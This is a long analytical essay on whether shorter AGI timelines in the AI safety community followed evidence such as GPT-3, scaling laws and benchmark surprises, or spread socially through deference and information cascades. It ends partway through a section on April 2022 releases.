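# Did shorter AGI timelines in the AI safety community follow the evidence?

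## The forecasts and the AI releases being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most purely cognitive work at least as well as people. In 2020, many people working on AI safety expected it around the middle of the century or later. By 2026, many expected it within a few years. Most of them say AI progress changed their minds. Critics say short estimates spread through a small community whose members talk to each other often. Both explanations could be true, of different people or in different years.

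The forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, show why it is hard to tell whether shorter timelines followed the evidence. His colleague Eli Lifland collected them in a January 2026 post for the AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In early 2020, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050. By that November, the date was 2030. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which brought AI to most people's attention, came out at least two years later, and his date moved only from 2029 to 2027 across both releases. The 2020 figures are uncertain because Lifland inferred 2050 from a 40% chance by 2040, and the 2030 figure was for a "point of no return", which might not coincide with AGI. Still, most of the change came well before ChatGPT, though OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, between the two 2020 forecasts.

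Dated records can often show whether a shift in timelines came before or after the public evidence, but dates alone can't show whether that evidence or other people's opinions caused it. Someone who changes their mind a week after a release may be reacting to the model or to what other people are writing about it.

### What a date stands for

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. Forecasters usually summarize it with the median, the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, hosts the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In one snapshot, the median was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and another quarter after April 2038, including 1.7% after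 2199.

AGI forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates, so the most likely year usually falls before the median. AI Futures Project complained that in early 2026 the Guardian and other newspapers had compared its old most likely year with newer medians and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo had moved his median later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030, but the newspapers' comparison didn't measure that change.

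When comparing forecasts, the event being forecast matters as much as the statistic reported. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy shaped much of the debate, forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Surveys of AI researchers cover high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Definitions of AGI also vary. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "most economically valuable work", which includes some physical work.

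Forecasters who expect the same future can still give different dates if they are asked about different terms. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that software will match people at desk work in 2032 and that robots will match plumbers in 2045. Ann, asked about AGI, might say 2032, while Ben, asked about HLMI, might say 2045. Forecasts can also share a date but refer to different events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post comparing several sets of forecasts, lists 2040 both as Metaculus's median for general AI in October 2022 and as Cotra's 2022 median for transformative AI (TAI), though a machine could pass the Metaculus tests without being transformative.

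The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although the two events sound similar, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. On HLMI alone, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. Comparisons over time are therefore much safer when the question stays the same.

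### Who is forecasting, and where the record is

The AI safety community is a loose group that includes researchers at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, the funders of much of their work, professional and amateur forecasters, and regular users of three linked discussion sites (LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum). They read one another's work partly because little else is available on AGI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues note that most writing on the subject appears on blogs, forums and prediction platforms, and little of it in indexed journals. Cotra's 2020 report, for example, appeared on LessWrong as a draft.

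Forecasters in this community usually know what the others think. In the summer of 2020, LessWrong users posted their full probability distributions in a shared *Forecasting thread*, and someone then combined them into one distribution with a median of June 2047. This is a useful measure of opinion on the site a few months after GPT-3, but it gives more weight to forecasts that received more votes.

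Platforms like Metaculus provide the most continuous record, because a question stays open for years and has an aggregate forecast for every day. Surveys reach people who wouldn't post on a forum. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent to a question gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. But their surveys ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and both ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two, so the results can't separate the effects of the two releases. Most respondents are also outside the safety community, so they serve more as a comparison group than as a record of that community's views.

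Individuals have also given forecasts in dated posts, comments and interviews. The great advantage of these is that a change in one person's estimate can't be caused by someone else joining the group. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, a LessWrong post, charts repeated forecasts by the same people for this reason. However, the definitions are looser. The post counts both a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work as close enough to AGI. It also rounds the forecasts to four dates, which is too coarse for comparison with particular releases.

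### The two Metaculus questions

Much of the argument about timing rests on two Metaculus questions, and neither asks about AGI in the ordinary sense. The easier one, number 3479, comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and opened on January 18, 2020. A comment under Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, preserves the criteria as they stood in March 2023. A single unified system must be able to do all of the following, each easy for a typical college-educated person:

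- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for text chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
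- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, number 5121, opened on August 23, 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on another forecasting site, requires one unified system that can:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine;
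- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, generally known as MMLU;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt.

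At least some humans must be able to do each of these. The question can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system qualifies, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The resolution date is the day the public first learns of the system, which may be later than the day it first works.

Metaculus has edited this wording. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the 75% minimum for every subject had been removed by February 2026, leaving only the 90% average. Some of the criteria must also have been written after the question opened, because they mention a "circa-2021" model car and APPS, which dates from 2021. The forecasts charted from 2020 to 2026 are therefore not all answers to the same wording.

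The model car task in 5121 requires robotics, so a forecaster who expects AI to do all desk work by 2028 can still give a later date for that question. In late October 2025, the median on the same site was October 2027 for 3479 and June 2033 for 5121, nearly six years later. One reader of Leong's post objected that the criteria are technical benchmarks that matter little in themselves, and that people presume they go along with the transformative abilities they really care about. That seems right, and it limits what can be inferred about AGI from the level of either median. It matters less for the direction and timing of changes in the medians.

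Metaculus computes its community prediction from each user's latest forecast, giving newer forecasts more weight. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the weight of the *n*th is proportional to *e*^√*n*. For a date question, Metaculus combines the forecasts using these weights and publishes the median of the resulting distribution. With 1,800 forecasters, about as many as question 5121 had by early 2026, the newest 42 forecasts have roughly 40% of the total weight and the newest 85 have roughly 65%. A few dozen people who update their forecasts after a release can therefore move the published median even if nobody else updates.

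The aggregate can also move when nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% give a community prediction of 60%, which drops to 50% when the middle one withdraws. This composition effect is a concern for questions that went from a handful of forecasters to more than a thousand over the years in dispute. Forecasters also don't answer in isolation. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest answers won't anchor later ones, but after that users see it unless they choose to hide it.

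### Releases, and what people knew before them

The table gives the date of first public announcement for the main releases from GPT-2 to early 2026.

| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 14, 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Wrote coherent paragraphs and attempted some tasks without specific training |
| May 28, 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Over 100 times larger; picked up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
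| Dec 8, 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion parameters; large gains on knowledge questions, smaller ones in mathematics and logic |
| Mar 29, 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | Beat Gopher at a quarter of the size by training on far more text |
| Apr 4, 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion parameters; better multi-step reasoning |
| May 12, 2022 | Gato (DeepMind) | One network that played Atari games, captioned images and moved a robot arm |
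| Jun 30, 2022 | Minerva (Google) | About 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems |
| Nov 30, 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A free chat interface to a model of the GPT-3.5 series |
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Took images as input; high scores on professional exams |
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | First reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering |
| Dec 20, 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | Big gains in mathematics, coding and abstract puzzles; on sale from April 2025 |
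| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | One product that switches between quick answers and long reasoning |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Even odds of finishing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Rival models released within minutes of each other; OpenAI said that its own had helped to create itself |

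A release is evidence for a forecaster only to the extent that it differs from what they expected, and the most publicized releases were not always the most informative. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But the data fitted a one-time bump at o3 followed by growth closer to the earlier pace, and GPT-5 was not a very large jump despite its name.

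ChatGPT is the clearest case of a release whose publicity exceeded its novelty. One participant in the EA Forum discussion *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?* had hardly changed their estimate because they had already seen other language models, though short timelines had begun to feel "a lot more real". *Updating my AI timelines* reports a shorter estimate after its writer used ChatGPT and similar models. He attributed this to his own earlier ignorance of evidence that had been public for some time, not to any major new capability in GPT-3.5.

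Some of the most important evidence came from research papers rather than product releases. On January 23, 2020, four months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". They found that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as a power law in its size, training data and computing power, over many orders of magnitude. The exponent for size was about 0.076, which means that ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16%, provided that data and computing power were not the bottleneck. A reader could infer that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, but not which practical abilities they would gain. GPT-3 later showed some of those abilities. Anyone who shortened their timeline in spring 2020 could have been responding to published evidence rather than to a new model.

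People inside the companies also saw models before the public did. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, seven months before its release and three months before ChatGPT's. Outsiders could hear about such models second-hand, and a forecast changed because of a well-founded rumour looks much like an ordinary change of opinion. Kokotajlo's move from 2029 to 2027 is recorded in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, but he had joined OpenAI that year, and GPT-4 already existed inside the company by then.

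## The case that estimates shortened because of evidence

People who say that AI progress shortened their timelines are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. From GPT-3 onwards, AI systems did things that informed people hadn't expected so soon.
2. Those results were more likely if AGI was near than if it was far away.
3. A reasonable person who saw them should therefore have moved towards an earlier date.

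If the premises are true, the conclusion follows from the rules of probability. People disagree about whether the results surprised anyone who had been paying attention, and about whether they were evidence for an early AGI date.

When a machine passes a test that people thought was hard, AI may be closer to human ability than they believed, or the test may have been easier than it looked. The result is better evidence for an earlier date when it removes a particular obstacle that someone already expected to slow progress. Matthew Barnett, who had offered bets against people with short timelines, explained in *Updating my AI timelines* that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step ruins the answer. Using the models persuaded him that this was no harder than other things they were already learning to do. Because the obstacle was part of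 why he expected slow progress, he then had reason to shorten his timelines.

### How one result can move a median by decades

Suppose that a forecaster in early 2020 considers two possible worlds. In the "scaling world", making existing systems larger leads to AGI soon. In the "slow world", it doesn't, and AGI has to wait for new ideas. She gives the scaling world 20% and the slow world 80%. Then a result like GPT-3 comes along, with new abilities that come mostly from greater size. She thinks this had a probability of 0.6 in the scaling world and 0.1 in the slow world. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the scaling world is

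(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%.

Suppose AGI arrives between 2028 and 2040 in the scaling world and between 2040 and 2120 in the slow world, with every year in each range equally likely. At first, only 20% of her probability falls before 2040, so her median is well into the slow world's range, at 2070. After the result, 60% falls before 2040, and her median is 2038. That one result moves her median 32 years earlier, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what either world would be like.

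The table shows how the answer depends on the numbers.

| What happens | Probability of the scaling world | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 20% | 2070 |
| The result appears | 60% | 2038 |
| The result appears, but had a probability of 0.3 in the slow world | 33% | 2060 |
| The result fails to appear | 10% | 2075 |

How much a result should change someone's estimate therefore depends largely on how likely the result would have been if AGI were far away. Someone who always expected language models to write fluently but do little else will put that probability high, so the same release may barely change their estimate. The median date also moves most when the probability of the scaling world passes 50%, so a moderate change in belief can make someone's median much earlier.

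Some forecasters do reason roughly like this. Irpan (2024), a machine-learning researcher who had published his timelines in 2020, thought that AGI would take a while if scaling stopped and not very long if it continued, and that the evidence suggested it would continue. But he brought forward only the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance and left his 50% and 90% dates alone, so a published median would not have shown the change.

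### Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest

The best evidence that AI progress was surprising comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up in 2021 on the forecasting site Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 participants gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four years, to reward accuracy.

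Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models, and the other two tested computer vision. Computer science students who tried the MATH problems scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the best model scored 44%, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Actual score |
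|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (classifying images altered to cause mistakes) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast startlingly fast when he first saw it, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. In a talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), he described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

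This is much better evidence than people's memories of being surprised. The forecasters wrote down their expectations a year in advance, said how uncertain they were, and had money at stake, though only about $80 per person for each benchmark on average. Hypermind's interface also sometimes stopped them from entering a distribution as wide as they wanted. As a check, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which could enter any distribution it liked. The MATH score that AI had already reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

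The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on June 30, the day of the deadline. The previous best was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Minerva had also trained on a large amount of mathematical text, so its score reflects more than the effect of making models bigger. The contest shows that good forecasters failed to see a jump coming, but it is weaker evidence that they underestimated progress in general, especially since progress on the adversarial images was slower than they expected.

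Forecasts on other questions were less one-sided. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited by the funder Coefficient Giving (2023, then called Open Philanthropy), found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress. Later forecasts of benchmark scores were also closer. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Ajeya Cotra also reported in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March, her January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle that year already looked too low.

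The claim that AI progress surprised informed people is well supported for language models in 2021 and 2022, but harder to defend for AI as a whole or for every year since 2020.

### Experts' reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4

The evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised people is mostly what they said afterwards. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, collected some of it in 2023. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, said that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised by the leap in systems like ChatGPT. Cotra had also spoken to many academics who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even though they had used the free version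 of ChatGPT. A survey of AI researchers a few months before ChatGPT's release provides some earlier evidence, since they expected several of the things it could do to be years away.

GPT-4 gave people in the AI safety community reason to be surprised. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put it in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom 10%. It solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. But on Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, both models were below the 5th percentile. The results therefore showed much more progress to someone who cared most about professional exams than to someone who cared most about difficult programming.

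People can misremember their own expectations in either direction. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled that researchers first dismissed GPT-3 as a disappointment, then within half a year were scrambling to explain how they had predicted it all along. Interviews with famous scientists are also a selective sample, because experts who weren't surprised are less interesting to quote. Most machine-learning academics are outside the AI safety community. Their surprise makes it more believable that people in the community were surprised too, but it doesn't show that surprise led those people to change their forecasts.

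### Evidence before a release, and after it

Even if evidence drives timelines, they need not fall just after major releases, because much of the evidence about a model can appear before the model does, as happened when Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020. The trends showed no sign of levelling off at the largest scales tested, so anyone who had thought that larger models would soon stop improving had good reason to reconsider.

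Getting from better text prediction to AGI takes a further argument, which the independent writer Gwern Branwen set out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3. The hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps with the training task, which for a language model is predicting text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to specify each character, and just learning which letters are common cuts that to about 5. Learning words and which of them go together cuts it to below 3, while people need about 0.7.

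As a model improves, its remaining errors become rarer and harder to fix. Always getting "he" or "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character, even though any reader would notice the mistake. To get closer to human performance, a model has to keep track of who is alive in a story, or work out where an argument is going. Gwern concluded that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand most of what people understand.

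He had never found this fully convincing as pure theory, because the necessary text might not exist or models might get stuck on superficial patterns. He had also expected the gains from scaling to start shrinking by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3, with 175 billion, stayed on the trend. This was a reason to change his mind in the summer of 2020, long before ChatGPT.

Forecasters can also learn results before they are public. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), one forecaster said he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before its release.

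Changing an estimate after a release can be just as reasonable, even when the release contains little that is new. Barnett had tried GPT-3, but he was never good at finding prompts that worked, and its replies were often incoherent. He called ChatGPT a bigger update than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. A commenter on Leong's post about Metaculus made a similar point about people with no access to early models. Because news about AI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, the commenter argued, these people had to use a system to tell whether it worked, as GPT-4 did and IBM's Watson, in the commenter's view, did not.

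In the worked example, an excited news story is about as likely in the slow world as in the scaling world, so it should barely change anyone's odds. A conversation in which the model solves a person's own problem is much harder to explain in the slow world. A person may therefore not have good reason to believe evidence until some time after it becomes public.

### Should GPT-4 have moved informed people?

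This explanation works less well for people who had followed the field closely. If they accepted the scaling laws in 2020, they should already have expected something like GPT-4, so its release in March 2023 should have changed their estimates very little. Critics sometimes say that people who are going to update should update all the way. On this view, an expert whose timeline fell sharply in 2023 either hadn't taken in the earlier evidence or was reacting to something else, such as other people's excitement.

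OpenAI's results make the objection look strong. Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, OpenAI researchers predicted its final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was very accurate.

The usual reply is that timelines depend on what a model can do, and the scaling laws predicted only its loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. Gwern extrapolated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would have a loss of about 1.24, down from about 1.73. He said he didn't know what new abilities that would bring, and that as far as he could tell nobody else did either.

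*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) gives examples of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% on MMLU at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at full size. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than as an average for the season. The loss is like the seasonal average because it is averaged over an enormous range of text, and any one ability affects only a tiny part of it.

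Later research mostly supports the reply. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases they examined. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identified one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model's score depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and the probability on the wrong options is hard to forecast. Even with its internal data, OpenAI could only partly predict GPT-4's coding results. Its researchers left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, and on the easiest group the model did worse than they had predicted.

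It also wasn't certain in 2020 that the scaling laws would hold for much larger models, even if everything in Kaplan and colleagues' paper was right. They calculated that their equations would contradict each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing power, give or take a factor of ten, and so had to fail by about that point. Gwern's figure for GPT-3 was 3,640, which is within that range.

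But the reply doesn't justify a large update for everyone. Loss can still be a useful guide to ability, since *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that the two correspond closely as long as the training data stay the same. More importantly, some people did predict GPT-4's scores. In July 2022, after Minerva's surprising results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. The best MMLU score, which came from GPT-4, was at the 66th percentile of his distribution, and the best MATH score, from a specially trained version of GPT-4, was at the 41st. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were far too low for a second time.

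Those scores were therefore close to what a forecaster like Steinhardt already expected. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example has reached 60% for the scaling world, and thinks GPT-4 had a probability of 0.9 in that world and 0.6 in the slow world. Her 60% rises to 69%, and her median moves from 2038 to 2036. For GPT-4 to move her median by decades, she would need to have been much more doubtful beforehand, or to have seen something in it that the benchmark scores missed, as the academics who were struck by its reasoning may have.

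Informed people had another reason to shorten their timelines after ChatGPT. Even someone who had foreseen all of its abilities could have learned from its reception that much larger models were coming sooner. In 2022 Gwern had predicted that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. He later called this his most important mistake, because ChatGPT's popularity panicked them into competing with it. Forecasters had also underestimated spending. In a 2022 tournament, according to Planned Obsolescence, both the AI experts and the generalist forecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost under $200 million, while Cotra thought the largest would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

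## The case that short estimates spread from person to person

The evidence for shorter timelines could be strong and still not be why most people shortened theirs. According to the social explanation, a few people reached short estimates through their own work, and most of the AI safety community adopted their conclusion. If everyone else would have kept their longer timelines had those few found the same AI results unpersuasive, then the results were not what changed everyone else's minds.

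Few people have time to study scaling laws, and it's normal to ask someone who has studied them. Short estimates can spread this way without anyone being foolish or dishonest.

### How an estimate spreads

The most obvious route is deference. A researcher working on a narrow safety problem asks a respected colleague when AGI is likely to arrive and adopts the answer. When explaining changes in his own timelines, Eli Lifland, for example, has mentioned spending time with people who had shorter ones.

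People can also lose track of where an opinion came from. Suppose someone gives the "scaling world" of the earlier example a 20% chance, then reads an argument she thinks is three times as likely to hold up if that world is real. Her odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. Over the next month, four friends tell her they expect AGI soon too. If all four got that view from the same argument, she has learned almost nothing new. If she counts them as four more independent reasons of the same strength, her odds rise to 243:4, or 98%.

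Recruitment can cause the same composition effect in the community as on Metaculus. People who think AGI is near have more reason than doubters to take up AI safety work and to stay in it. One critic wrote on the EA Forum that the movement's turn towards AGI had alienated them from a community they once liked. In April 2022, a commenter replying to Evan Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) warned that recent AI news had also brought new forecasters to the Metaculus questions.

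Finally, it's easier to raise money and find readers for a problem that is five years away than for one that is fifty years away. This incentive probably affects the estimates people state more than the ones they privately hold, but the stated estimates are the ones other people hear.

A social explanation also has to account for why estimates became shorter rather than longer, because conformity alone doesn't favor either direction. Suppose five friends have median dates of 2030, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2080, and each moves halfway towards the middle one. Their dates are now half as far apart, but the middle date is still 2050. For it to move earlier, the people with early dates must have more influence than the others. Recruitment and incentives could both give them more influence. So could the fact that someone who expects AGI in five years has more reason to keep writing about it than someone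 who expects it in fifty.

### The cascade model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that even rational people can lead one another to the wrong answer. In an information cascade, each person does best to copy the people who went before, regardless of their own information.

In a simple version applied to AGI, forecasters speak one at a time, and each says either "near" or "far". The two answers are equally likely to be true at the start. Each forecaster has some private evidence, which points to the right answer two times in three. Each also hears all the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

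The first forecaster can only follow her own evidence, so she is right with probability 2/3. If the second forecaster's evidence agrees with her answer, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin. When she is right, he is also right with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6. When she is wrong, he repeats her mistake with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

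| First two answers | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 | Everyone afterwards gives the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | Everyone afterwards gives the wrong answer |
| One of each | 2/9 | The answers cancel out and the third forecaster starts afresh |

To see why two matching answers are enough, suppose that the first two forecasters said "near" and the third one's own evidence points to "far". Two answers of "near" are 2.5 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far (5/9 against 2/9), while her own evidence is only twice as likely if AGI is far. "Near" is still more likely, by 5 to 4, so she says "near". She would have said the same if her evidence had pointed to "near", so the fourth forecaster learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same choice she did, as does everyone after him. A thousand people can therefore end up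 agreeing because of two people's evidence, or one person's evidence and a coin toss.

Since a split restarts the process, the group eventually settles on the right answer or the wrong one in the ratio 5 to 2. It is therefore wrong 29% of the time, only slightly better than the 33% for one person alone. If 101 forecasters had shown each other their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 0.03% of the time.

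The agreement is also fragile. Suppose that after a thousand answers of "near", everyone sees one new piece of evidence for "far", no stronger than each forecaster's private evidence. The odds in favor of "near" fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next person whose own evidence points to "far" will answer "far".

### Do AGI forecasters fit the model?

The model doesn't fit people who publish probabilities well. If the first forecaster had said 67% and the second 50%, everyone would have known that the second's evidence pointed the other way, and the group would have lost no information. Publishing reasons also helps, because readers can check an argument instead of counting the people who accept it. Unlike the people in the model, real forecasters can also revise their answers as new AI systems come out.

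But a lot of talk about timelines is much closer to "near" and "far" than to numerical estimates. Gaensbauer thought that several hundred longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future, had recently adopted much shorter timelines. He had read the opinions of dozens of them, and they almost never gave numbers. When someone leaves a PhD to work on AI safety, or a funder turns down a slow project, others also see a yes-or-no decision but little of the reasoning behind it.

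The model's assumption that people have independent evidence also fits badly, though in this case reality may be worse than the model. Everyone saw the same GPT-3, so a hundred people's surprise at it isn't a hundred separate pieces of evidence, even if each of them thought about it alone.

Forecasters can still double count each other's views when they publish probabilities. A published number might be a forecaster's inside view, which is the estimate they reach from their own model and arguments, or their all-things-considered view, which also takes into account what other people think. If Ann moves towards Ben's estimate and publishes the result, and Ben then moves towards Ann's, he is partly deferring to himself. Readers can only combine the two estimates properly if they know how much Ann and Ben each adjusted for the other's view.

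*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of research, concludes that learning from others can either pool information efficiently or stop people learning altogether. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether members of the AI safety community made their forecasts better or worse by talking to each other.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

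The complaint that short timelines spread for social reasons is older than GPT-3. In a July 2019 essay called "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that social and political pressures were distorting estimates, especially towards early dates. She wrote that people were "being duped into believing a lie", and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

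Much of Taylor's argument was about money. To justify a large grant, a project's leader has to promise something worth that much. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project got 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, but by 2013 many people already considered it a failure. Taylor also thought that fear of rivals building AGI first gave people an excuse to spend more and to keep their reasoning private.

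Taylor's other evidence was how AI researchers treated critics. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that deep learning was bad at reasoning, some researchers replied that he should offer an alternative, or take his criticism to the field rather than the press. Taylor objected that if critics must always bring their own plan for AGI, the only stories left are ones in which somebody has such a plan.

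Replies on LessWrong seriously weakened this part of the essay. Taylor had quoted a reply to Marcus by Zachary Lipton, a professor, who said she had left out context. She added a correction noting that Lipton agreed with Marcus about reasoning. Other readers pointed out that several of the researchers in question had publicly said AGI was far away. One objected that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures towards long timelines. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written one as compelling.

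I think the most revealing part of the essay is a concession near the end.

Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had believed the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon. Her social explanation therefore depended on her judgment that the evidence was weak. One commenter who had worried about hype in 2019 wrote six years later that people promoting AI had been right that it was underrated, whatever their incentives.

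The essay's date is also a problem for the social explanation. If pressure towards short timelines was already strong in 2019, it's odd that so many people in the community still expected AGI around mid-century in 2020. Constant pressure can't explain why estimates fell when they did, unless it grew or something else triggered its effect.

### The alarm of April 2022

Several striking AI results came out in the first week of April 2022. Google announced PaLM on April 4, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, two days later. Google researchers also presented SayCan, which used a language model to choose the steps for a robot to carry out, and Socratic Models, which combined separate models for text, images and sound by passing text between them.

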